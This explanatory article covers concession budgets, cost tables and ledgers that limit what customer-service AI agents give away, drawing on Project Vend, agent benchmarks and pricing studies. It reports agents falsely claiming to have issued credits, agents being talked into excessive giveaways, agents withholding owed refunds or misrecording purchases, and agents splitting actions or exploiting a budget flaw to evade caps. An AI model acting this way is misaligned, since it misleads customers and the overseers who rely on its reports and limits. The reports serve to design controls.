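# Concession budgets and ledgers for AI agents that serve customers

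## What a concession budget is and why a discount cap is not enough

A concession budget is a single limit on the total cost of what an AI agent may give away to a firm's customers. The firm prices every kind of concession, from a price cut to a free delivery, in the same unit and keeps a running record of what the agent has offered and granted. The more familiar discount cap is not enough because it limits only price reductions, and an agent that sells, handles complaints or tries to keep a departing customer can usually give away other things too.

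### How an agent acts, and what it only says

According to the law firm Cripps, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, uses the term "agentic AI" for systems that can pursue goals, plan steps and act with little or no human intervention. Firms use these agents to serve customers, and the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives examples such as answering queries, recommending products and processing refunds.

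An agent is built around a large language model, a program that generates text. Since text alone can't move money, the model acts by writing a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something. A refund request, for instance, includes an order number and an amount. The agent's software passes the call to the firm's payment or order system, which either carries it out or returns an error.

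An agent can tell a customer about a credit without issuing it, or issue it without telling the customer. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in simulated companies with ten business systems, including customer records and support tickets. A software gateway between the agent and those systems let the agent read data but blocked every request that might change it. In most tasks, the gateway answered blocked requests with an error stating that nothing had changed. In one task, set at the support desk of an online shop, the user asked the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer. None of the agent's tools could issue a credit, so a correct reply would not confirm one.

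Across all tasks, the researchers classed 290 of 2,304 answered runs, about one in eight, as false claims, and every model produced at least one. Typically the gateway refused a change and the model then told the customer or a colleague that the change had gone through. The 290 runs include patient records and ticket updates as well as money, so they don't show how often models claimed to have issued credits when they hadn't. The count is also lenient because Sadon and colleagues excluded messages that a model sent in the same turn as the change, before any error could come back, even though a customer on a live system would still have read them.

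What an agent tells a customer can cost the firm money. Under the CMA's guidance, a business is as responsible for its agent's conduct as for an employee's, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) made the same assumption in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* In ServiceBench, their complaint-handling test with 2,500 scenarios, they instructed each agent that any promise it made would count as a company commitment. A limit that acts only on tool calls can't stop an agent from writing "I've added $50 to your account". Once the agent has sent that message, the firm must either honour it or disappoint the customer a second time.

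### Concessions and owed remedies

For budgeting purposes, a concession is anything of value the firm gives a customer beyond the standard terms of sale. Types of concession include discounts, store credits, free shipping, upgrades and free trials. A refund or compensation to which law or contract entitles the customer is an owed remedy, not a concession. In the UK, the CMA points firms to the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which covers faulty goods, and to 2013 regulations that cover customers who change their minds. A firm's own terms can entitle customers to more, for example by extending the returns period.

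The instructions that Ng and colleagues gave their agents draw this line in practice. The agent could offer a goodwill voucher or credit of up to $200 per case. It could also offer a refund up to the price the customer had paid, or compensation up to the loss the customer claimed, but only where the company's record supported the payment. If the record left doubt, the agent could promise no more than a review. (Goodwill strictly means a customer's favourable disposition to the firm; by extension people use the word for a gesture that should restore it.)

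In one of the simulated complaints, a hotel guest had to change rooms at one in the morning because nobody could turn off the shower. The agent refunded $169 for the night and added a $100 goodwill credit. Only the credit belongs in a concession budget, because the agent chose to give it, while the refund had to be justified by the facts on record.

If refunds for faulty goods drew on the same limit as goodwill, one bad shipment could exhaust the limit, and the agent would begin to refuse refunds that customers are legally entitled to. UK authorities can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer protection law, so the savings are not worth the risk. Treating goodwill as a substitute for a remedy is also a mistake. In another ServiceBench conversation, a 71-year-old wheelchair user complained that a driver had refused to help him and had made demeaning remarks.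 The agent gave him a $50 goodwill credit and then declined three times to refund the fare, saying the driver had completed the ride. Whether the company owed him the fare depends on the law and the company's terms, not on the credit.

The line between a concession and an owed remedy can also move. A refund on day 31 is a concession if the return period is 30 days, but it becomes an owed remedy if the firm extends the period to 60 days in its terms. A credit may become owed as soon as the agent promises it, if the promise binds the firm. This is the main reason to check the budget before the agent makes an offer, while the firm is still free to refuse.

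### Discounts and concessions on a government form

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for federal agencies, spent years trying to get sellers to report everything they gave their customers. Its sales-practices form provides a useful working definition of what sellers give, because GSA had to specify what counts. The chart in *Solicitation provisions and contract clauses* has five columns: the customer, the discount, the quantity the customer must buy to earn it, the delivery terms, and concessions.

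GSA defined "discount" and "concession" in clause 552.212-70, dated August 1997 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2009). A discount is "a reduction to catalog prices (published or unpublished)". Discounts include rebates, quantity discounts, purchase option credits and any other term, except a concession, that reduces the money a customer ultimately pays. A concession is "a benefit, enhancement or privilege (other than a discount)" that either lowers the overall cost of the customer's purchase or encourages the customer to complete it. The clause's examples are a freight allowance, an extended warranty, extended price guarantees, free installation and bonus goods.

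GSA's definition of a concession thus excludes discounts, while a concession budget includes them. GSA itself has also used the word in the wider sense. Under its contract clause *Discounts for Prompt Payment* (2019), officials count discounts for early payment when they compare a seller's "concessions" to different buyers.

The narrow definitions can classify equivalent offers differently. Suppose a seller charges $10 a unit and adds a free eleventh unit to every order of ten. The buyer pays $100 for goods with a list price of $110, the same as with a 9.1% quantity discount, but the free unit counts as a concession and the quantity discount counts as a discount. Store credit is harder to classify because it lowers the price of the next order rather than today's, so it could count as either. A limit on discounts covers store credit only if it counts as a discount, while a limit on total cost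 covers it either way.

GSA evidently saw that sellers could shift value between discounts and concessions. It asked each seller whether the government's terms matched the best price any customer received, counting "discount and concessions in any combination", but gave sellers no way to add the two up. The form recorded discounts as percentages and concessions as written descriptions. A seller who gave one customer 12% off and another 8% off with free installation had to judge for itself which was the better deal.

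Sellers also had to disclose on the form when they departed from their stated practices, how often, and what controls they had in place. GSA's *Instructions for Commercial Sales Practices Format* lists, among typical departures, a one-time goodwill discount to compensate a "disgruntled customer", which is the kind of concession a complaint-handling agent makes.

GSA is phasing out the form. According to GSA's *Federal Supply Schedule Pricing Disclosures and Sales Reporting* (2025), a June 2025 policy change replaces it with mandatory reporting of individual transactions. GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule (MAS) Modification Guide* (2026) extends that reporting to every category of goods and services, and the old form remains only for contracts that have not yet moved to the new system. The current list in *Part 552* no longer includes the clause with the definitions. In its announcement of the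 change, GSA describes the new system as a way to gather data on the prices that agencies pay. GSA is moving from stated policy to records, which are also the basis of a concession ledger. However, a price record captures a discount directly but misses free installation, which leaves the price unchanged.

### A 10% limit and the ways round it

An online shop forbids its agent to give any discount above 10%. A customer with a $150 pair of boots in her basket asks for 20% off and threatens to buy elsewhere. The agent declines but offers a $25 store credit and free express delivery, and she accepts. The agent broke no rule, and the shop's discount report shows nothing because the boots sold at full price, yet the customer received about as much as the $30 she asked for.

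Limits on a single type of concession are common, perhaps because they are easy to write. *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025), a test of conversational agents, includes an airline policy that lets the agent give some passengers a certificate "as a gesture" after a cancelled flight or certain delays. The certificate is worth $100 per person in the booking for a cancellation and $50 per person for a delay, so a family of four could receive $400 for a cancelled flight. The formula sets the value of certificates but does not assign a value to any other concession.

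A firm might respond by setting a separate limit for each type, such as $15 in discounts, $25 in credits and $12 in shipping per conversation. An agent can then grant the maximum of each, so the real limit is $52, which nobody at the firm chose. Or the firm might forbid most types, as Ng and colleagues did when they allowed their agents only goodwill credits, refunds and compensation. That closes the gap, but it rules out gestures that please customers and cost little, such as an upgrade to a room that would otherwise stand empty.

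### Cost table, aggregate cap and ledger

The remedy has three parts. The first is the firm's cost table, which lists how many cost units each type of concession uses. One cost unit is one dollar of expected cost to the firm. Expected cost can differ widely from the amount the customer sees. A $25 credit costs nothing if the customer never spends it, and accountants call the unused share of credits, points or vouchers breakage. A free room upgrade may cost only the extra cleaning, but if another guest would have paid for the better room, the firm loses that sale, which is called displacement. Goodwill can reduce the expected cost, since a concession that brings a customer back may earn more than it cost, but it is the hardest entry in the table to justify with numbers.

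An aggregate cap is a single limit on the total cost of all types of concession. Owed remedies don't count toward it. With the boots, the agent could still choose a discount, a credit or free delivery, or combine them, as long as the total stayed within the cap. The firm can set the cap per case, per customer or per period. A cap per case does little about a customer who opens five cases, and a monthly cap may leave nothing for a customer with a serious complaint on the 30th.

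The concession ledger records every concession and its cost, from the first offer to its use, expiry or reversal. Reservation sets aside the amount before an offer goes out, so that no other conversation can spend it. Settlement later replaces the reserved amount with the actual cost or a final estimate. A program outside the model, placed like Sadon and colleagues' gateway, should check the balance so that no customer can persuade the model to skip the check. This program can only block the tool call, so somebody also has to compare the ledger with the conversations to find promises that were never recorded.

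A concession budget limits what the agent gives away. It is separate from the cost of running the agent, which engineers often call the "budget." Sadon and colleagues spent $4 to $162 per model on 123 runs each, or about three cents to $1.30 a run. A single $50 credit costs more than dozens of such runs, so a firm that tracks only its computing bill misses the larger expense.

Evidence on whether such a budget works comes from several fields. Firms' own records come first, including those from Project Vend, in which Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop. Theory follows, with a worked example of the single cap, and then accounting, which is relevant to the prices in the cost table. Next are experiments with customers that test whether later sales cover the cost of goodwill concessions. Then come software studies on keeping a ledger correct when many conversations use it at once,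 simulated trials of AI agents, and the methods auditors use to check concessions.

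## What happened in firms that limited or tracked only some concessions

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Its reports include counts of what the agent gave away before and after Anthropic tried to make it stricter. Decades earlier, consultants who studied human sales forces had put dollar amounts on the same kind of problem.

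### Anthropic's shop and its supervising agent

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, ran the shop, which began as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and in the first phase they talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave away goods, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. After an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes. It was offering them again within days, Anthropic reported, and the shop lost money.

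Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius got a manager, a CEO agent named Seymour Cash that was built on the same underlying model. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius reported back in a Slack channel. One of Cash's messages read, "All financial decisions require CEO approval. No pricing under 50% margin."

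The margin rule limited only prices. If margin means the share of the selling price left after the cost of the goods, an item that cost the shop $10 had to sell for at least $20. A discount to $18 would have broken the rule, but a $20 refund after the sale or a $20 credit towards the next one would not, because the recorded price would still be $20. The approval rule did cover refunds and credits, but Cash judged requests one at a time, and Anthropic describes no limit on their total.

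After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved nearly nine in ten.

In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders later explained how that happened. Axel Backlund said that Cash was strict at first, but Claudius would describe a customer's difficult situation and Cash would agree to an exception. After enough back and forth, the two agents would hold the same view. His co-founder Lukas Petersson suspects that both reverted to being the helpful assistants they had been trained to be, despite their instructions about profit. Whatever the cause, a supervisor that accepts most arguments for an exception doesn't effectively limit concessions.

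### Did the shop give away more or less?

Anthropic's percentages count concessions but leave out their value. Suppose the average cost of each type stayed the same, and let D, G, R and C be the dollars the shop spent on discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits before Cash arrived. The change in the total is then

−0.8D − 0.5G + 2R + C

and the total rises whenever 2R + C is larger than 0.8D + 0.5G. Nobody outside the project can say which side was larger. The table works through an invented shop where a free item costs $10, a refund $15 and a credit $10. The last two columns differ only in the size of the average discount.

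| Concession type | Number before | Number after | Total cost if a discount averages $4 | Total cost if a discount averages $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100 | 20 | $400 → $80 | $1,000 → $200 |
| Free items | 20 | 10 | $200 → $100 | $200 → $100 |
| Refunds | 10 | 30 | $150 → $450 | $150 → $450 |
| Store credits | 20 | 40 | $200 → $400 | $200 → $400 |
| All types | 150 | 100 | $950 → $1,030 | $1,550 → $1,150 |

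The shop gives away $80 more than before when discounts are small, even though it makes a third fewer concessions. It saves $400 when discounts are large, and breaks even when the average discount is $5.

The table also treats every refund as a concession. If all the refunds were owed remedies, such as for goods that never arrived, they would be excluded, and the total for the shop with $4 discounts would fall from $800 to $580. The firm's classification of refunds alone can therefore turn an increase into a saving. Anthropic doesn't separate owed refunds from concessions. It calls both refunds and credits entirely forgone revenue, which fits refunds better, since a credit costs the shop nothing until a customer spends it.

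The counts also can't isolate Cash's effect, because there was no comparison shop without a supervisor and Anthropic made other changes during the same phase. It moved Claudius from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it a customer database, an inventory list that showed what each item had cost, and links for collecting payment before it placed an order. Anthropic also added a second agent to design merchandise and opened shops in New York and London. More sales would bring more refunds under any policy, and Anthropic gives no rate per sale.

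Anthropic attributes part of the drop in unwise discounts to better prompts, and adds that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Weeks with a loss became rare, but the company suspects the shop made money in spite of Cash. It has more praise for a procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. There is evidence, however, that the mix of concessions shifted from price cuts towards refunds and credits. The theory of substitution between concession types predicts such a shift when a firm restrains one type more than the others, but here it could have had other causes.

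### The shop in 2026

Later accounts are positive but give few figures. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Petersson, whose company built the shop, as saying that after six months the shop did so well it became a bit boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. He gave no figures for concessions. Backlund said on Latent Space that with newer models Claudius is better at not quoting prices that are too low, so it has less need of a strict manager, and Cash now works on new projects. This suggests that discounting has improved, but it doesn't show what happened to refunds and credits.

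Backlund also described a case in which Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it. Claudius had already begun the checkout and saw the message only after the order had gone through. A limit that one agent sends another as a chat message can arrive too late, and so could an instruction to stop issuing credits.

Lichtenberg reports that in a separate trial with about 25 *Fortune* journalists, another Andon Labs agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. If an agent's own notes can be wrong about purchases, they are a poor basis for a concession ledger.

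Customers who try to exploit an agent can still do far more damage than Anthropic's employees did. Anthropic lent Claudius to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Pressure for profit can have the opposite effect and lead agents to withhold refunds they owe. In one of Andon Labs' simulations, an agent promised a refund for a faulty product and never paid it, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes another that ignored complaints which should have led to refunds. Both agents would have looked thrifty in a report that counted owed remedies as concessions.

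### What the invoice leaves out

Companies with human salespeople have long had trouble seeing how much they give away in total. In *Managing Price, Gaining Profit* (1992), McKinsey consultants Marn and Rosiello proposed a way to add it up, which they called the pocket price waterfall. It starts from the list price and subtracts each deduction, whether or not the deduction appears on the invoice. The remainder is the pocket price, the money the company keeps from the sale.

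One of their examples is a manufacturer that sold linoleum flooring to retailers at a list price of $6.00 a square yard. A discount for order size and another to meet competition brought the invoice price to $5.78. The manufacturer then gave up 30 cents for prompt payment, 37 cents for annual volume, 35 cents for promotions, 20 cents towards the retailer's advertising and 9 cents for freight, which left it with $4.47. Only 22 cents of the $1.53 it gave up per yard appeared on the invoice. Companies that monitored prices at all mostly monitored the invoice.

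No single later deduction mattered much, and the company recorded them in different accounts: payment discounts under interest expense, advertising money under companywide promotion, and freight with other transport costs. To find the total for one customer, a manager would have had to collect figures from several departments. Marn and Rosiello report drops from invoice price to pocket price at six other companies, ranging from 16.7% at a maker of consumer packaged goods to 28.9% at a lighting supplier.

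A decade later, McKinsey's consultants found much the same at a global seller of light bulbs and fluorescent lights. *The power of pricing* (Marn, Roegner and Zawada, 2003) reports that the company's average invoice price was 32.8% below list. Deductions that did not appear on the invoice took another 16.3% of the list price, or about 24% of the invoice price, so the company kept about half of the list price.

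Bain & Company gives a lower figure. Working with Pricefx, a seller of pricing software, it analysed a global sample of industrial companies and found that the average business lost over 6% of revenue to discounts and other leakage off the invoice. Freight that the supplier paid for and never recovered headed the list. Bain considers free freight especially wasteful because, unlike a rebate, it often earns the supplier little in return.

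A fertiliser manufacturer in Bain's article lost money through the combination of two company policies, free shipping that included returns and a separate discount for volume. Customers learned to order more than they needed, collect the discount and send the surplus back, so the company paid to ship a heavy product twice. The loss went unnoticed for years because no one had both the information and the incentive to find it.

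All of these numbers come from consultancies that sell pricing advice. Bain's 6% is at least an average over a sample, while McKinsey's figures describe companies that its consultants chose to write about, some with their identities disguised. The waterfall also includes more than a concession budget would. It counts discounts that a salesperson grants to keep one account, which are concessions, but also volume bonuses that every dealer can earn under the standard terms, which are part of the price even when they are well hidden. The studies are therefore better evidence that firms don't keep track of the total than of how large an agent's concessions would be.

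### Favourite customers at Castle Battery

Averages don't show which customers get the largest concessions. Marn and Rosiello use the term "pocket price band" for the range of pocket prices for one product across customers and orders. At the flooring manufacturer, pocket prices ranged from $3.80 to $5.80 a square yard, so the lowest was about 35% below the highest. They found wider bands at other companies, up to 70% at a supplier of computer peripherals and 500% at a maker of fasteners.

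Their longest case, somewhat disguised, is the Castle Battery Company, which made replacement car batteries. One common model brought in $20 on average, but some units brought in $14 and others $25. Managers assumed that large accounts were getting the low prices, as company strategy intended, but when they checked 50 accounts they found no relation between size and price. Many of the small accounts with low prices had dealt with Castle for 20 years or more and knew whom to call at headquarters. A call might get them an extra discount, another percentage point of advertising money, or 30 more days to pay.

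These customers had learned from experience to do what the boots customer did by accident. They asked for value in whatever form somebody at Castle was free to give, and no one there was tracking the total. Castle's staff gave way to familiarity much as Seymour Cash gave way to stories about customers in difficulty.

In response, Castle capped exception discounts, which salespeople negotiated to match competitors, at 5%, and granted them only after someone had estimated the effect on volume and margin. It also began to record the significant off-invoice deductions for each transaction, and tied part of its salespeople's pay to the pocket price. It gave the sales force nine months to renegotiate the worst accounts or replace them. In the first year, the average pocket price rose by 3%, volume stayed flat and operating profit grew by 42%.

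Marn and Rosiello estimate that each 1% increase in Castle's price raised its operating profit by 14%, so the 42% profit gain follows from the 3% price gain and is not separate evidence. Castle introduced several measures at once, as Anthropic's shop did, so no one can tell which of them worked.

The quarterly report that Castle's president began to use is closer to a concession ledger than anything in Project Vend. It lists each deduction for a product line and compares two periods:

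| Dollars per battery | Fourth quarter 1989 | Fourth quarter 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Base price | 27.83 | 28.40 |
| Standard dealer discount | 4.05 | 4.26 |
| Order-size discount | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Exception discount | 2.98 | 2.27 |
| **Invoice price** | **20.12** | **21.16** |
| Cash discount | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Cost of waiting for payment | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Advertising contribution | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Merchandising allowance | 0.71 | 0.60 |
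| Annual volume rebate | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Freight | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| **Pocket price** | **16.96** | **18.18** |

A report on exception discounts alone would show a saving of 71 cents, but the president couldn't tell from it whether salespeople had made it up to customers elsewhere. Here he can see that they hadn't, because deductions off the invoice also fell, from $3.16 to $2.98. This doesn't prove that a firm can cap one type of concession without increasing the others, because the 1990 figures predate the cap. Marn and Rosiello use the same figures to illustrate Castle's problem before the reform, and an exception discount of $2.27 is 8% of the base price, well above the new cap.

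### Setting a target for the whole

The lighting supplier had a similar problem with small, long-standing customers and went further by setting an explicit pocket price target for each account, based on its size, type and market segment. Marn and colleagues report that the target guided every new negotiation. This is a human precedent for a concession budget measured by value. If a product lists at $100 and the target is $55, the salesperson can give up to $45 in discounts, rebates, advertising money and freight, and a larger rebate leaves less for freight.

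A target like this is looser than an aggregate cap because negotiators can relax it during a negotiation. It also applies to an account's normal prices, whereas an agent's cap would apply to what the agent gives beyond them. In the year after the company's first round of measures, which consisted of renegotiating accounts, stricter discount rules and better tracking, pocket prices rose by 3.6% and operating profit by 51%. These results don't test the targets, which Marn and colleagues describe as a longer-term step in addition to those measures.

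Even a complete list of price deductions leaves out free services. A North American manufacturer of tempered glass for trucks and farm machinery made each piece to a customer's design, and retooling, technical support and other special services cost it 17% of its target base price on average. Because these costs don't lower the price, McKinsey's consultants also calculate a pocket margin, which is the pocket price minus product costs and the cost of serving the customer. More than a quarter of the glass company's sales had a pocket margin below the 12% it needed to break even. One of its remedies was to start charging for last-minute technical support. An AI agent that offers free installation or an emergency delivery is making the same kind of concession, so a cost table has to include such services.

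Customers may value a dollar more in one type of concession than in another. Tech-Craft, a microwave oven maker described in Marn and Rosiello, gave retailers an average of 39.1% off list price through 11 deductions. It found that most retailers compared brands by invoice price less the cash discount and took the other deductions for granted. So it moved its largest hidden deduction, the annual volume bonus, onto the invoice, using an estimate of each retailer's purchases and correcting it at the end of the year. Sales through the same stores rose by 11% without deeper discounts. There was no comparison group here either, but the case is an argument for limiting the total cost of concessions and leaving the choice of type open, since a ban on one type may remove the concession that customers notice most.

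A limit on total concessions can also become a target. Marn and Rosiello observe that salespeople know how far their company will let them go, and will go that far unless their pay gives them a reason not to. Castle could give its salespeople that reason through its bonus scheme. An AI agent earns no bonus, so if a firm tells it that $50 is available, $50 may become its usual offer to customers who complain.

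## How one cap over all concession types works

Before an agent makes an offer, a program outside the model adds the cost of that offer to the cost of everything the agent has already given away in the case. If the sum is within the cap, the agent may make the offer. Write S for the cost units used so far, c for the cost of the new concession and B for the aggregate cap. The test is then

S + c ≤ B

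and S rises by c each time an offer passes. The type of a concession matters only through its cost.

US federal employees follow a similar rule for gifts. *Exceptions to the prohibition for acceptance of certain gifts*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lets an employee accept unsolicited gifts worth up to $20 in total from one source on one occasion, and up to $50 from that source in a calendar year. In one example, an association thanks a speaker with a framed map worth $18 and a mug worth $15. The speaker may keep either one but not both, because together they are worth $33. A limit of $20 per item would have allowed both. The regulation counts gifts at market value, while a concession budget counts concessions at their cost to the firm, but both apply the cap to the total.

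### Why separate caps don't hold down the total

Separate caps let an agent give away their sum, and it may have good reason to do so. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward when each action also uses up limited supplies. In one of its examples, every action earns the same reward but draws on its own supply, which is enough for B uses. A program that always takes the same action earns B rewards before it runs out, while one that rotates among all d actions earns d times as much. If the actions are types of concession, the supplies are separate caps and the reward is a satisfied customer, then an agent that learns to please customers will learn to use every cap.

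Economists have a more general account of why activity shifts when an employer controls only part of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. They begin with a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, the best reward for the measured task comes from a fraction whose numerator is

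B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other for the worker, and C₂₂ is how much harder extra effort on the unmeasured task makes further effort on that same task. When the tasks compete for the worker's attention, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should reward the measured task less, sometimes not at all. When effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more.

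Holmstrom and Milgrom add that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making competing tasks less attractive. A cap on discounts encourages store credits in the second way, even if nobody at the firm intended it, because a credit is the easiest way left to satisfy the customer once the agent has used up its discounts. This applies where the two are substitutes. If two concessions go together, as free installation does with an upgraded appliance, a limit on one may reduce both.

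An agent differs from a human worker in a way that makes the problem worse. A teacher has limited hours, so more drilling leaves less time for other work. Time doesn't limit an agent's credits in the same way, so without a cap on the total, it can give more of one type of concession without giving less of another.

The same theory is a reason to be cautious about rewarding the agent for thrift instead of capping its concessions. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose work is worthless to the homeowner without courtesy and attention to detail, which no one can measure. They proved that the best contract in this case pays a fixed amount, with no bonus for measurable results such as finishing on time. They also mention that a sales force may build up customers' goodwill, which a firm can't measure. An agent scored on every dollar it saved would have a reason to neglect goodwill,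 and Andon Labs' profit-driven agents did withhold refunds. A cap avoids this because the agent gains nothing by spending less than the limit, but for the same reason, a cap alone won't stop it from spending the full amount.

### A $200 order

Suppose a shop will deliver a $200 order late. To keep the customer happy, its agent takes $10 off the price, gives a $30 store credit, switches the order to express shipping, upgrades the product and adds a free trial month of the shop's membership. The shop has a $20 discount cap. The costs below come from the shop's cost table.

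| Concession | Cost to the firm | Running total | Running total under the discount cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 discount | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $30 store credit | $19.20 | $29.20 | $10.00 |
| Express shipping | $9.00 | $38.20 | $10.00 |
| Product upgrade | $11.00 | $49.20 | $10.00 |
| Trial month | $5.50 | $54.70 | $10.00 |

The agent has given away more than a quarter of the order's value, and the discount cap would still let it take off another $10. Five separate caps of $20 would not have helped either, since each of these concessions costs less than $20.

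The shop replaces the discount cap with an aggregate cap of $25, and the agent proposes the same concessions in the same order. The discount passes and brings the total to $10. The credit fails because it would bring the total to $29.20. Express shipping passes and brings the total to $19. The upgrade fails because it would bring the total to $30. The trial month passes, so the customer gets three of the five concessions at a cost of $24.50.

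A different order gives a different result. If the agent starts with the credit, only the trial month still fits. There are 31 ways to choose one or more of the five concessions, and 13 of them stay within the cap. These are the five to which the agent could add nothing more:

| Combination | Total cost | Left under the $25 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit, trial month | $24.70 | $0.30 |
| Discount, express shipping, trial month | $24.50 | $0.50 |
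| Discount, upgrade | $21.00 | $4.00 |
| Express shipping, upgrade | $20.00 | $5.00 |
| Upgrade, trial month | $16.50 | $8.50 |

The agent can also offer a smaller concession. The $30 credit costs 64 cents per dollar of face value. If smaller credits cost the same per dollar, the $15 left after the discount would cover a credit of about $23.

Separate caps could also limit the total to $25 if they were small enough, for instance $5 for each of the five types. But then the agent couldn't make any of these offers, because even the trial month costs $5.50. A single cap gives the shop the same limit and still lets the agent give the customer what she wants most.

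### Ten small refunds or one large one

An agent or a customer can also get round a limit by splitting one large concession into small ones. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) analyses this problem for contracts that insure companies against the actions of their AI agents. In Chen's model, the company running the agent pays the insurer a charge for risky actions and tries to pay less. It can spread the actions over new sessions, additional agents or differently labelled categories, each of which starts with an empty account.

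Chen gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. Each account charges nothing on the first $100 and 50 cents on every dollar above that. A company with $1,000 to refund opens ten accounts, puts $100 through each and pays nothing. Chen's solution, aggregate settlement, adds up everything under the same control and applies one formula to the total. In the example, that formula charges 50 cents on every dollar, so the company pays $500 however it divides the refunds.

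The $500 results partly from adding up the accounts and partly from a change in the formula. If Chen had kept the free $100 and applied it once to the whole amount, the charge would have been $450.

In general, let E₀ be the total at the start of the period, E the amount the company adds, and Φ the formula that turns a total into a charge. The company owes

Φ(E₀ + E) − Φ(E₀)

and Chen proved that no way of dividing E into parts can lower it. The proof is short because the parts enter the formula only through their sum. For a concession budget the formula is simpler still, since the charge is just the cost.

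The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. Chen requires that the company can't keep an action out of the total by relabelling it, handing it to another agent or passing it through a related business. In effect, someone has to observe every action, and a shop will often fail to do that. Its agent might waive a restocking fee, move a customer up the repair queue or promise to hold a sale price for a month, and the total won't change if the cost table has no entry for these favours.

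The setting also differs, since Chen's company is trying to outwit an insurer, while in a shop the more likely culprit is a customer who opens ten chats to collect ten $10 credits. The addition works no matter who does the splitting or why. But Chen limits the combined result to five listed kinds of gaming, which don't include, for example, manipulating the data the insurer uses to set its charges.

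Chen also proposes that when an action has more than one possible meaning, the contract should reserve the amount for the most expensive one. Suppose a badly formed tool call could be either a $400 refund, for which the contract reserves $200, or an irreversible email containing a $400 invoice, for which it reserves $400. The contract would then reserve $400.

The shop could adopt the same rule. Suppose its agent proposes to tell the customer that "next month is on us". The offer could mean the trial month, counted at $5.50, or a $30 credit, counted at $19.20, so the program reserves the larger amount. If the customer already has the $10 discount, $19.20 doesn't fit under the cap, and the agent has to make the offer more specific before it can go ahead.

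Failed calls need their own rule. In one set of Chen's test runs, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid calls about 36% of the time. If a contract charges nothing for these failures, an unreliable model can cost the company less than a reliable one. Chen would therefore charge a fee for each failure and send the case to a person. Shops also have reason to check failed calls because the agent may already have told the customer that the credit is coming.

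### Caps for a case, a customer and a day

A firm can combine caps per case, per customer and per period, and each offer must then stay within all three. A daily cap of $2,000 covers 80 cases at the full $25, or 250 cases at an average of $8.

The federal gift regulation combines two caps in this way. A source that gives an official the $20 maximum twice in a year can give only $10 more that year. The regulation also defines what counts as one source and one gift. If four employees of the same contractor each give an official a $10 gift during the year, the official must count the gifts as $40 from one source. Six people from six different contractors can't each put in $20 for a $120 desk clock, because the clock is a single gift worth more than $20. A firm needs similar definitions for its customers, or a household with four accounts can collect four allowances.

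Developers already have software that puts one budget inside another. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for programming AI agents, an agent that hands work to a second agent also hands over part of its budget. The software deducts that part from the first agent's balance so that the two can't both spend it. An early version let an agent increase its own balance by handing over a negative amount. It also let agents keep running after they had used up their dollar budget. The developers fixed both faults in the next version.

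The shop would do better to deduct money from its $2,000 daily budget only when it reserves the cost of an actual offer. If it deducted $25 whenever a case opened, it could never exceed the budget, but the 81st customer would get nothing, even if the first 80 only wanted to track a parcel.

A company can use data to decide how large the daily cap should be. *Next Best Action* (2026) estimated how much coupons raised the long-term value a company could expect from its riders, under coupon budgets of different sizes. Each additional dollar of coupons added less value than the one before. At the company's historical rate of couponing, the best policy was very selective about which groups of riders got coupons, while with no limit it gave them at every stage of the customer relationship. A company with similar estimates for its own concessions could set its cap at the point where another dollar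 of concessions brings in less than a dollar of profit. These are a model's estimates for coupons, however, and the returns on credits for angry customers may follow a different pattern.

### Keeping owed remedies outside the cap

Remedies that a customer is owed don't count towards any of the three caps. Otherwise, refunds for ten lost $200 orders would use up the whole daily budget. The gift regulation has a similar exclusion. When an official's cousin works for a contractor, a birthday present from the cousin doesn't count towards the $50 limit on gifts from the contractor if the separate exception for family gifts allows it.

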